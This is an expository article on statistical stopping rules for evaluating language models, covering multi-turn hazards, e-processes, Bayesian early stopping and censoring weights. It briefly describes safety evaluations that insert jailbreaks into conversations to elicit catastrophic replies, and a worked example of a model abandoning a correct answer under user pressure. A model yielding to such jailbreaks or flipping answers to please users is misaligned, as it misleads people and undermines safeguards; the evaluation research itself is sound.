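# When to stop sampling a model's conversation: sequential stopping rules in adaptive evaluation

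## The decision to continue or stop, and what it costs

A sequential stopping rule is a procedure for deciding, as data come in, whether to collect more. In language model evaluation, it determines how many replies an evaluator pays for before moving on. Statisticians have studied the general problem for decades as sequential analysis. Multi-turn conversation tests are a newer form of it, because every turn costs money and the behaviour of interest may appear late, rarely or never.

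The evaluator sends a set of test prompts to the *target model*, the model under test. After each reply, a *judge* decides whether the event of interest, such as an unsafe reply or a solved task, has occurred. The judge may be a person, a program or a second language model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, has this structure. Its multi-turn part runs 16 models through real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks every reply. All 15 models that were also tested on the single-turn version failed at least one check in a larger share of conversations than of single queries. Grok-4.7, the model with the lowest violation rate, did so in 39% of conversations and 32% of single queries. Part of the gap arises because each check spans several replies in a conversation, so a score depends partly on the number of turns. The number of turns also accounts for most of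 the test's cost, and the evaluator has a limited *budget*, the total number of turns or samples they can pay for.

### One conversation, turn by turn

Suppose a target model has correctly answered that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the evaluator wants to know whether pressure will change the answer. The first follow-up asks whether the model is sure, and the second appeals to what most people believe. The model keeps its answer both times. In the third, the user claims to be a geographer and insists on Sydney, and the model switches. The *event time*, the number of turns until the event (here, the switch) first occurs, is three. If the evaluator had set a *horizon* (the largest number of turns a conversation may run) of eight, five turns would be left unused. If the evaluator had stopped after the second turn, the result would have been a *censored conversation*, one that stopped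 before the event occurred, and the evaluator would know only that the event time is greater than two.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested nine models this way, with up to eight hostile follow-ups after a correct first answer and 36,951 turns in all. It describes the results with the *hazard*, the probability that the event occurs on the next turn, given that it has not occurred yet. If 10 of 100 conversations like the one about Canberra fail on the first turn, the hazard is 10%. If 9 of the remaining 90 fail on the second, it is again 10%, and if 27 of the remaining 81 fail on the third, it rises to a third. The share still intact after three turns is the product of the chances of getting through each one, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 54%.

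A *stopping rule* determines whether to continue or stop based on what the evaluator has seen so far. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) contains a simple one, in which the simulated driver ends the conversation once no goal from the opening request remains open, but never before about half the maximum number of turns.

### Another turn, another sample, or the end of the test

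Three decisions are called stopping, and it is easy to apply a result about one to another where it does not hold.

Taking another turn extends the conversation, so the target model's new reply depends on everything said so far. The evaluator learns whether the event happens on that turn. An evaluator who stops too soon misses events that need a long build-up.

Drawing another sample means sending the same prompt again from a fresh start, so that earlier replies have no influence. The evaluator uses these samples to estimate how often the prompt leads to the event. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared smaller samples with the majority verdict of 20 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, one sample per prompt agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and reaching 95% took at least three. These figures overstate how reliable small samples are for safety evaluation, because a prompt that produces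 one unsafe reply in 20 has a majority verdict of "safe", and a single safe sample then counts as correct.

The decision to end the whole evaluation concerns the score across all prompts. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, separates choosing the next test item from deciding when to stop. A typical stopping rule ends the evaluation when the interval around a score is narrow enough or when one model is clearly ahead of another. The amount of testing this saves varies, and if two models are close, the evaluator may end up running almost the full benchmark.

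The decisions to continue or stop all share one budget of turns. An evaluator who drops a conversation can use the saved turns to sample the same prompt again, or to try a prompt they would otherwise have skipped.

### How long the wait is when samples are independent

If each reply to a prompt has the same probability p of being unsafe, independently of earlier replies, the chance that n samples contain no unsafe reply is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the first unsafe reply is sample n is (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p. The number of samples needed to get an unsafe reply therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the simplest case of its event time, the number of generations until a prompt produces an unsafe response.

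If a model's probability of giving an unsafe reply is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs 1,000 samples on average to see one. Ten samples contain no unsafe reply 99% of the time. The number needed varies widely. Half of all attempts find an unsafe reply within 693 samples, but 37% have found none after 1,000, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000. For rarer behaviour, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the rarity. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses for each of 20 prompts because they wanted about 500 examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. This was feasible because the model was very small and the responses stopped at 50 tokens (word fragments).

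The geometric distribution is memoryless. If p is known to be 0.001, the expected remaining wait after 500 clean samples is still 1,000, so the money already spent is no reason to continue or stop. In practice p is unknown, and a clean run is evidence that it is low.

That evidence matters because prompts differ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, success can improve far more slowly, along a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates dominate the tail. Differences between prompts affect the hazard in the same way. Suppose half the prompts have an unsafe probability of 10% and half of 0.1%. On the first sample, the hazard across the whole set is about 5%. Among prompts still clean after 50 samples, it is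 about 0.15%, because nearly all the risky ones have dropped out. Each prompt's own probability stays the same throughout, so an evaluator who reads the falling curve as the behaviour of a typical prompt will be wrong about both kinds.

### Why the simple case fails in conversation

In a conversation, p can change from turn to turn. An attacker may rewrite the request after each refusal, or a tool that was available at turn two may be gone at turn five. Davidov and colleagues point out that even a regenerated reply in a chat product may depend on the replies before it. In all these cases the event time is still well defined as the first turn on which the judge reports the event, but a single probability no longer describes it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured hazards and found near-flat curves in some models, an early spike in others and two separate peaks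 in a third group.

The error from assuming a constant hazard can be large. If a target model has a hazard of 1% on each of the first four turns and 20% on each of the next four, an evaluator who stops every conversation at turn four sees the event in about 4% of them. Extending the 1% hazard to eight turns gives a forecast of 8%, but the true figure is 61%. Running more four-turn conversations would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not improve the forecast, because they all end before the hazard rises.

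The turns of a conversation depend on each other because they share a history, so an evaluator who treats five turns as five independent observations will report more certainty than the data support.

### The fixed design

The obvious alternative to a stopping rule is to give every item the same number of conversations and every conversation the same number of turns. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, using a framework called C3LLM to certify the risk of multi-turn conversations. They took 68 harmful scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each scenario, they built a pool of 100 related but milder queries and defined four random procedures for combining queries into a sequence of five. Some of these procedures insert jailbreaks (text meant to defeat a model's safeguards) or adjust the next query when the model refuses.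 They drew 50 sequences from each procedure and had GPT-4o judge whether the responses were catastrophic.

The statistics work because the unit is the whole conversation. Turns within a conversation may influence one another in any way, but the 50 conversations are independent draws from one distribution, so the number of catastrophic ones follows a binomial distribution. Wang and colleagues compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation is catastrophic. The interval contains every probability under which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, would each have a chance of 2.5% or more.

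For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with jailbreaks inserted, the median interval ran from 0.721 to 0.935. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological scenarios, it ran from 0.001 to 0.106, the interval produced by one catastrophic conversation in 50. If none of the 50 were catastrophic, the interval would be 0 to 0.071. The lower end is then uninformative, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes of the same method, and the upper end is too high to distinguish a risk of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 10,000. To lower the upper end to 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,700 conversations, none of them catastrophic, or more than 18,000 turns, for a single procedure in a single scenario.

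Wang and colleagues settled on 50 conversations because the intervals looked stable from there on. That was a judgement about how much sampling the extra precision justified, since the width keeps shrinking roughly with the inverse square root of the number of conversations, and 200 would halve it. The choice of five turns affects the result more deeply. Longer sequences generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude, while gpt-oss and Mistral changed little. The certificate therefore covers only the risk within five turns.

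With 68 scenarios, four procedures and 50 five-turn conversations for each combination, the full design requires 68,000 replies per target model. Evaluators can stop a conversation after a catastrophic reply without losing information about its label, because later turns cannot change it. With a constant hazard of 30% per turn, this shortens the average conversation from 5 turns to 2.8. With a hazard of 1%, it shortens it only to 4.9. Stopping at the event therefore helps most with models that fail often and very little with the safer models, on which evaluators spend the most. To reduce the number of replies substantially for safer models, an evaluator also has to stop conversations in which no catastrophic reply has appeared yet, which loses information.

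The fixed design can still be a strong alternative because its conversations can all run at once and its interval needs no correction for decisions made during sampling. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used synthetic data to compare ways of choosing which item to query next and found that uniform sampling sometimes beat the more adaptive rules.

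### Cost, variance, coverage and breadth

*Cost* here means the number of turns or samples. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts it the same way, so extending a conversation from turn a to turn b uses b − a turns, or fewer if the event occurs before turn b. Counting tokens, money or time instead can change how the rules rank, because the target model reads a longer history at later turns and a rule that waits for each verdict takes longer to run. Cheng and colleagues require the total to stay within budget in every run, whereas Davidov and colleagues require this only of the expected total, so a single run may exceed the budget.

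*Variance* measures how much an estimate would move if the evaluator repeated the test. For rare events, it depends almost entirely on the number of events found. With 500 examples, the number Xun and colleagues aimed for, the typical error is just under 5% of the estimated probability, but with a single example it is about as large as the estimate itself.

*Coverage* is how often a bound or interval is right. A 95% interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions of the procedure. The term also applies to a lower predictive bound, which is a number of turns that the event time should reach or exceed with a stated probability. *Breadth* is how many test items the evaluator samples at all. Much of the literature also calls this coverage, which is confusing because an evaluation can sample every test item and still produce a poor interval.

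Cheng and colleagues describe an evaluator who plans five runs on each of 880 coding tasks but can complete only a fraction of the 4,400. Running each task once covers every task, and the resulting score is exactly right if the five runs on each task would always have agreed. The evaluator cannot know this from single runs, so an interval with valid coverage must stay wide. Using 220 more runs for second attempts at randomly chosen tasks provides evidence of how often runs agree. In replays of recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this allocation of 1,100 runs gave narrower intervals on average than uniform sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

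How much to repeat prompts rather than add new ones depends on where the variation lies. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) traced 80% of the variance to differences between items. The best plan there was to add items until they ran out and only then vary the wording of prompts. At the smallest budgets, asking each question three times instead produced intervals with too little coverage. Repetition matters more for rare safety failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) put about 225 prompts to each model three times, as a conventional benchmark might, and then 100 times at the least random setting. This increased the number of replies per model from about 675 to 22,500 with the same prompts, and allowed estimates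 of failure rates that three samples cannot resolve.

A strict budget limits the accuracy that any stopping rule can achieve. Cheng and colleagues prove this by considering the case where every event happens on the last turn or not at all. A conversation stopped early then gives no information about its outcome, however the evaluator chose where to stop. For 4,400 planned conversations of five turns and a budget of 5,000 turns, their formula gives a worst-case typical error of at least 1.1 percentage points for any method. Running 1,000 randomly chosen conversations to the end keeps the typical error to 1.4 points or less. An adaptive rule can beat this fixed design by a wide margin only when events, or reliable signs of them, come early.

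## Ending an evaluation early without distorting its result

An ordinary significance test assumes that the evaluator fixed the sample size before seeing any data. Suppose the claim under test is that a target model gives an unsafe reply at most 1% of the time. The evaluator rejects the claim if the p-value, the probability of seeing at least this many unsafe replies at a true rate of 1%, is 5% or less. One unsafe reply among the first five is enough to reject it, because the chance of any unsafe reply in five is 4.9%. An evaluator who checks after every reply therefore has a 4.9% chance of a false rejection by the fifth, which is almost the whole permitted 5%. If they continue, two unsafe replies by the 35th also count as significant, and the chance of a false rejection rises to 8.3%. Further checks can only increase this chance, because the evaluator stops at the first rejection and has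 no later opportunity to reverse it.

Stopping early can also inflate the estimated rate of unsafe replies. An evaluator who stops at an unsafe reply within the first five will report a rate of at least 20%, even if the model's true rate is 1%.

Peter Armitage and colleagues worked out the size of the problem in 1969 for normally distributed data, with a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced looks:

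| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false rejection is certain if there is no limit on the number of looks at the data. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. If an evaluator recalculates a 95% interval after every reply, the chance that it excludes the true value at some point is far higher than 5%.

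### Wald's test and the e-process

Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control. It allows a check after every item and compares two specific hypotheses, here unsafe-reply rates of 1% and 5%. The evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the evaluator multiplies it by the probability of that reply under the 5% hypothesis divided by its probability under the 1% hypothesis. An unsafe reply multiplies the evidence by 5, and a safe one by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The evaluator rejects the 1% hypothesis if the evidence reaches 20, and the 5% hypothesis if it falls to 1/20.

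Suppose the second and fifth replies are unsafe and the other three are safe. The evidence rises from 0.96 to 4.8, falls to 4.4 after the next two safe replies, and then rises to about 22, so the test stops. It takes 39 safe replies to cancel one unsafe reply, and 73 safe replies in a row are enough to reject the 5% hypothesis.

A fixed design with error rates of at most 5% in both directions needs 181 replies. Wald's test needs roughly 80 on average if the true rate is 5% and roughly 115 if it is 1%. A single run can still need well over 181, especially if the true rate is near 2.5%, where the evidence tends toward neither conclusion.

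The modern generalisation of Wald's ratio is the *e-process*. It is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis (the claim under test) that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops. In symbols, E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ and every probability distribution that the null hypothesis allows. *Ville's inequality* then limits the false alarms. For any error rate α,

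P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. If an evaluator stops the first time the evidence reaches 20, the expected value of the evidence at stopping is at most 1. So 20 times the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 1, and that chance is at most 1 in 20. This holds for any number of looks, which makes the test *anytime-valid*, meaning it keeps its error guarantee however often the evaluator checks and whenever they stop.

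Wald's ratio meets the definition. At a true rate of 1%, the expected factor for the next reply is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. At lower rates it is below 1, so the test covers the whole claim of "at most 1%". Statisticians often describe this as betting against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. A large profit is evidence that it is false.

An evaluator who is free to stop at any time gets a weaker result from the same replies. If the evaluator had fixed the sample at five replies, two unsafe ones would give a p-value of about 0.001, whereas evidence of 22 corresponds to a p-value of 1/22, or 0.045.

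The choice of alternative also matters. If the true rate is 3%, the evidence grows so slowly that the test needs more than 350 replies on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 2%, the evidence tends to shrink, even though the claim of "at most 1%" is false. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried an e-process that replaces the fixed alternative with an estimate from earlier replies. The guarantee still holds as long as the evaluator sets each bet before seeing the reply it applies to.

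E-processes suit multi-turn conversations because they allow turns to depend on one another. If the hazard is at most 1% on every turn, whatever happened before, the expected factor for the next turn is at most 1, so the evaluator can keep multiplying factors across turns and conversations. If the product reaches 20, that is evidence that the hazard exceeded 1% on at least one turn, but it does not identify the turn or show that the average hazard was above 1%.

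### Audits that go looking for failures

Zhou and colleagues used e-processes for audits in which the auditor picks each test case based on earlier results. Because the auditor is looking for weak spots, such an audit cannot estimate the average failure rate, but it can test the claim that the model meets a minimum score in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The auditor bets against that claim with each case from a suspect subgroup.

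A second e-process tests the auditor's claim that, within a set budget of cases, their search will settle on failing subgroups. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. If the second e-process reaches it, the test rejects the auditor's claim and the model passes this particular audit. An auditor can establish a failure after a handful of cases, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability that an anytime-valid test rejects the auditor's claim before the budget is used up cannot exceed the test's error rate.

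One experiment used GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and simulated a model with degraded performance in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could establish it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed it, and their audits frequently passed the flawed model. The passes were statistically correct, since those searches would not have found the problem, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the model was sound.

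The second test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. An adaptive auditor without access to the category labels still learned to sample mostly from the weak categories.

### Scores and rankings with e-processes

E-processes can also produce a confidence interval. The evaluator runs one e-process against each possible value of the score and keeps every value whose e-process has stayed below 20. Repeating this at each step gives a series of intervals called a confidence sequence, and with at least 95% probability, all of them contain the true score. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

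*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a large pool of test items that are expensive to label. A smaller surrogate model predicts the result for each item. The estimate combines the known results, the predictions for the remaining items and a correction from the newest label. The correction is the prediction's error divided by the probability of picking that item, which lets the evaluator favour informative items without biasing the estimate. Weights that correct for conversations cut short use the same idea.

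*CELEUS* first shows that the problem with repeated looks occurs in an existing evaluation method, Cer-Eval, which uses the same results to group items and then to calculate its interval. In simulations where the evaluator stopped at a target width, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

On three benchmarks, with a target width of 5 percentage points, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. On MMLU, the median number of labels fell from 8,144 to 3,242. A simplified version with no surrogate, which sampled uniformly without replacement, needed 5,110, so much of the saving did not require a surrogate.

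The reported saving is relative to another anytime-valid method. On these benchmarks, both methods used more labels than a well-planned sample whose size was fixed in advance, which would need at most about 1,540 randomly chosen items for a conventional 95% interval of the same width.

The method also saves only labels, not model replies, because its sampling rule uses the target model's outputs for the entire pool. It therefore does not reduce the largest cost for an evaluator who pays mainly for the target model's turns. The pool also has to be large if the score is meant to apply beyond it. The interval includes an allowance for the difference between the pool and the wider population, and this allowance depends only on the size of the pool. With the settings in the experiments, the allowance alone takes up the full 5 points when the pool has about 3,500 items or fewer, unless the score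 is close to 0 or 100%.

*CELEUS* also reports a single best estimate, but the guarantee applies only to the interval. The estimate is unbiased when the sample size is fixed in advance, but may be biased when the data determine when sampling stops.

Hsu and Shekhar also explain why uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. Their adaptive rule greedily picks the question that it predicts, from other models' past results, will add most to the evidence. These predictions are poor when the new model differs from the earlier ones. A second problem remained even when they supplied the true probability of a correct answer to each question. In the betting version, a question with a small chance of selection gets a large correction when it does come up, so the evaluator has to keep every bet small to prevent the evidence from becoming negative. For a candidate score of 50%, giving one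 question a tenth of its uniform probability cuts the largest allowed upward bet from 0.67 to 0.095, so evidence builds up slowly. With uniform sampling, the betting version was competitive in all five of their synthetic settings, although no rule was best everywhere.

Rankings add another source of error. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce more than two false differences on average. SERPANT, the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, runs an e-process for each pair as human preferences come in and limits the chance of any false claim across all pairs. It arranges the comparisons like a tournament, so that annotators spend their time on the models that are hardest to separate. Limiting errors across all pairs requires stronger evidence for each one. The simplest correction for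 45 comparisons would raise the threshold for each e-process from 20 to 900.

A valid stopping rule may also never trigger. *Deadline-Valid Replay* used an e-process to compare ways of running Qwen2.5 models under time limits, such as answering at once or sampling several answers first. The apparent leader varied with the task and the deadline. The largest final e-value in any comparison was 3.675, far below the threshold of 20, so none of these leads was established.

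### Stopping at a target precision

Many evaluators want to estimate a rate rather than test a particular hypothesis. They can stop when the estimate is precise enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, an open-source tool for this that works with its evaluation framework, Inspect.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method, which is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution over possible rates and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A 97% credible interval contains 97% of the posterior probability. Optstop ends sampling when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points by default. It applies the rule both to repeated attempts at a single item and to a whole group of items, such as one model on one task. The group-level model uses each item's results to help estimate the success rates of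 the others, while allowing those rates to differ.

Sampling can also end while the interval is still too wide, if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Optstop fits a line to the most recent widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper. This prevents an evaluator from sampling indefinitely for a precision they cannot reach, but it means an early stop does not guarantee the target width.

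For the main test, Pilditch ran nine evaluations of about 200 items with ten repeats each, and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81% on average. The scores at those stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 points at most. Optstop would have skipped the largest share of trials in evaluations with continuous scores, because a graded score carries more information than a pass or fail.

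These figures show that the full runs were much larger than this precision required, but not that an adaptive rule was necessary. Pilditch also drew random samples of the same size as the stopped runs, and for pass/fail and continuous scores the random samples' averages were within 1.7 points of the full result. Optstop adds a way to find a sufficient sample size without knowing it beforehand.

Stopping early can also reduce the range of items tested. Every item remains eligible until the group stops, but in the continuous settings sampling ended after 54 to 142 trials, so some of the 200 items never came up. This may not matter for an average score, but the evaluation would miss an unusual failure on one of the skipped items.

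### The safeguard near zero

A target width in percentage points is a weak requirement for rare events, since an interval from 0 to 4.9% satisfies it. With a uniform prior and independent replies, a simplified version of the rule would stop after 68 safe replies in a row. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, half of all runs would stop there without producing an unsafe reply.

Optstop therefore has a safeguard for estimated success rates below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and it makes the slope rule five times stricter. In the simplified example, the evaluator would then need about 350 safe replies before stopping. This is an improvement, but a model with an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce 350 safe replies in a row about 70% of the time.

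The main test did not exercise the safeguard because its lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on synthetic data in which 0.65% of the trials were successes. Without the safeguard, sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, sampling continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. However, the safeguard was set to switch on below 10% in this check, and the default is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so the safeguard may not switch on when it is needed.

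The safeguard also applies only to low scores. Pilditch designed it for capability tests, in which a single rare success can be the important finding. In a safety test that scores safe replies as successes, rare unsafe replies leave the score near 100%, where there is no safeguard. Evaluators looking for rare unsafe replies should therefore count those as the successes.

### Whether the reason for stopping matters

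Pilditch justifies repeated checks with the *stopping rule principle*. The posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data at each possible rate. The reason for stopping changes neither, so on this view it does not affect the conclusion.

Suppose a model solves 3 of 12 tasks, with the third success on the twelfth task. One evaluator had planned to run 12 tasks, while another had planned to stop at the third success. For a success rate p, the likelihood is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁹ under both plans, so two Bayesians with the same prior reach the same posterior. A frequentist, who judges a method by how often it would be wrong in repeated use, tests the claim that the model solves at least half of such tasks and gets a p-value of 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. The p-values differ because they also depend on results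 that could have occurred but didn't, and those differ between the plans. Bayesians find it strange that an evaluator's unexpressed intentions should change what the same 12 results show.

Frequentists object that an evaluator's intentions about when to stop affect how often people are misled. With normally distributed data and a flat prior, the 95% credible interval is identical to the ordinary confidence interval, so Armitage's figures apply to it as well. If the true difference between two models is zero and an evaluator stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, they will wrongly report a difference within 100 looks in 37% of evaluations, even though each posterior is calculated correctly from its prior.

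Bayesians reasonably reply that a flat prior gives no probability to a difference of exactly zero, so an evaluator who thinks zero is possible should use a prior that gives it some probability. The evidence against zero then behaves like an e-process, so it rarely becomes large by chance. If true rates vary as the prior describes, credible intervals also contain the true value at their stated frequency, on average, whatever the stopping rule.

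The disagreement is therefore about whether an average over the prior is good enough. It often is for routine capability scores, but it is less satisfactory for a safety claim about one model, because evaluators seldom have good grounds for a prior on a new system's unsafe rate.

Optstop is less vulnerable to the objection than a rule that stops when an interval excludes zero, because it stops based on the interval's width, not its position. But with pass/fail outcomes, intervals are narrower near 0 and 100%, so runs that happen to look most extreme tend to stop first. The principle also does not strictly cover optstop's treatment of single items, because the prior there depends on the data. Pilditch argues that this has little effect by the time sampling stops on an item, because the prior's influence fades quickly.

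Coverage is a larger concern. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and never when the rate was exactly 0 or 100%. The simulations used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping was not the cause, but a stopping rule based on the interval's width has the same problem. Pilditch therefore presents the width, not frequentist coverage, as the guarantee.

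### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical trials have long used a simpler remedy, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how many times to look and applies a stricter threshold than usual at every look. In Stuart Pocock's 1977 version, the threshold is the same each time. For five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the standardised difference has to exceed 2.41 instead of the usual 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value below about 1.6%. If the test never stops early, it needs about a fifth more data than a fixed design with the same 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

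*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method and lets the evaluator stop when two models clearly differ, when the difference is too small to matter, when the score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when more data would add little. The paper applies these rules to recorded results from 206 vision-language models.

The headline saving of 80% applies to a single model's score with a margin of 2.5 points. The results show that this margin is the half-width of the interval, so the full interval is 5 points wide, although the abstract calls 2.5 points the width. Accepting a margin of 3 points reduced the required data to about 15% of the benchmark, while a margin of 1.5 points required about half. Stopping when precision levelled off saved 44% and widened the margin by only 0.13 points.

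The evidence for the method's validity is theoretical. Pocock's guarantee holds if the observations are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal and the number of looks is fixed in advance. Arviv and colleagues state these conditions but do not report how often their intervals missed the true score or how often they wrongly declared a difference. They also write that the evaluator may stop for any reason. Doing so at a planned look does not increase the risk of declaring a false difference, because only crossing the threshold counts as a finding, but the guarantee does not cover unplanned looks.

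The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of models without correcting for the number of comparisons, a simplification they acknowledge. With a 5% false-positive rate for each comparison, up to about 50 pairs could show a difference even if the models were equal.

In the same comparisons, the sequential method separated 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55%. But the sequential method could continue to the full benchmark of 14,400 items when a pair was close, and Arviv and colleagues note that the fixed-sample analysis was more powerful per item.

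In multi-turn tests, only whole conversations meet the independence requirement. Optstop requires something slightly looser, that the order of observations within a group carries no information, but successive turns fail that too when the hazard changes.

### What the savings depend on

The number of items needed to separate two models depends most on the gap between them. It grows with the inverse square of that gap, so a gap of 1 point takes about 16 times as many items as a gap of 4. In the comparisons by Arviv and colleagues, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed no more than 40% of the benchmark, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it. When models within 2 points of each other were treated as equivalent, many of the close comparisons needed few items again, because the evaluator no longer had to find out which model was better.

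The size of the original plan matters almost as much. A rule can remove 90% of an evaluation only if the plan was about ten times larger than necessary. In a smaller test of optstop, with 100 items and five repeats on each of three tasks, the saving was 60% at the same target width of 5 points and 92% at 20 points. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that leaner designs leave fewer trials to remove, although removing each one may save more if the trials are long and expensive. It suggests running the tool first on a completed evaluation, then alongside a full one, before letting it stop an evaluation early.

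Comparisons between methods are easier to interpret when only the stopping rule changes. Balkır and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. They took a fixed-length adaptive test that chooses informative items and allowed it to stop early, which reduced the number of items by a further 32% and the cost by 42%. These reductions are smaller than 80% or 97%, but they are probably a better guide to what stopping adds to an already efficient evaluation.

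In a multi-turn test, the saving also depends on how the evaluator treats conversations that are still running when the evaluation ends. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 conversations at once, each ongoing conversation has a 10% chance (the hazard) of reaching an unsafe reply on every turn, and the evaluation ends after turn three. About 27 conversations have finished with an unsafe reply, and the other 73 are still running. Scoring only the finished conversations gives a failure rate of 100%, because a conversation finishes early only if it fails. Counting the unfinished ones as safe gives 27%, which is correct only for a horizon of three turns.

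## Learning from conversations that were cut short

To estimate the failure rate over a longer horizon, the evaluator has to let at least some conversations run that far. Suppose 40% of conversations with a target model produce an unsafe reply within eight turns, 10% in the first two turns and another 30% in the next six. An evaluator who doesn't know this starts 200 conversations but cannot afford to run them all to turn eight, so they toss a fair coin before each one. After heads the conversation may run to turn eight, and after tails it stops at turn two. If the results match the probabilities exactly, the evaluator sees this:

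| Coin | Conversations | Unsafe in turns 1–2 | Unsafe in turns 3–8 | No unsafe reply seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Tails | 100 | 10 | not run | 90 |

The 90 conversations that were cut short after tails, while still clean, are censored. Dropping them leaves 50 unsafe conversations out of 110, or 45%. Counting them as safe gives 50 out of 200, or 25%. Collecting more conversations would not bring either figure closer to 40%.

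*On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains that dropping censored cases overstates the risk in medical studies too, because people whose events would come later are more likely to leave the study first. Counting the 90 conversations as safe understates the risk because about 30 of them would have failed later.

If a conversation can end in success or failure, dropping the unfinished ones can raise or lower the score. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) studies answers to mathematics questions under a token limit. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered the same question correctly after 1,478 tokens and incorrectly after 3,032, and a third attempt had no answer at the limit of 4,096. Accuracy among finished answers is therefore 100% with a limit of 2,000 tokens and 50% with a limit of 4,096. The paper avoids this by modelling correct and incorrect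 answers as two competing events and treating unfinished answers as censored.

### Weighting by the reach probability

In the coin example, the evaluator can leave out the conversations that stopped at turn two and count each one that was allowed to run to turn eight as two, itself and one that stopped. The 40 unsafe conversations after heads then count as 80 out of 200, which gives the correct rate of 40%.

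The same correction works for any *reach probability*, the probability π that the evaluator allows a conversation to run to a given turn. The *censoring weight* is 1/π. Let R be 1 if the toss allows the conversation to reach that turn and 0 if not. Let Y be 1 if the event would occur by then, which has probability p. The evaluator averages RY/π, and needs to know Y only when R is 1. Since the toss is independent of what the target model would say,

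E[RY/π] = E[R] × E[Y] / π = π × p / π = p.

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every π above zero, but its variance depends heavily on π. The quantity RY/π equals 1/π with probability πp and is otherwise 0, so its mean square is p/π and

Var(RY/π) = p/π − p².

With n independent conversations, the variance of the average is this figure divided by n. For 1,000 conversations and a true rate of 10%, the typical errors are:

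| Reach probability | Censoring weight | Conversations allowed to run, on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 500 | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 3.1 points |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10 points |

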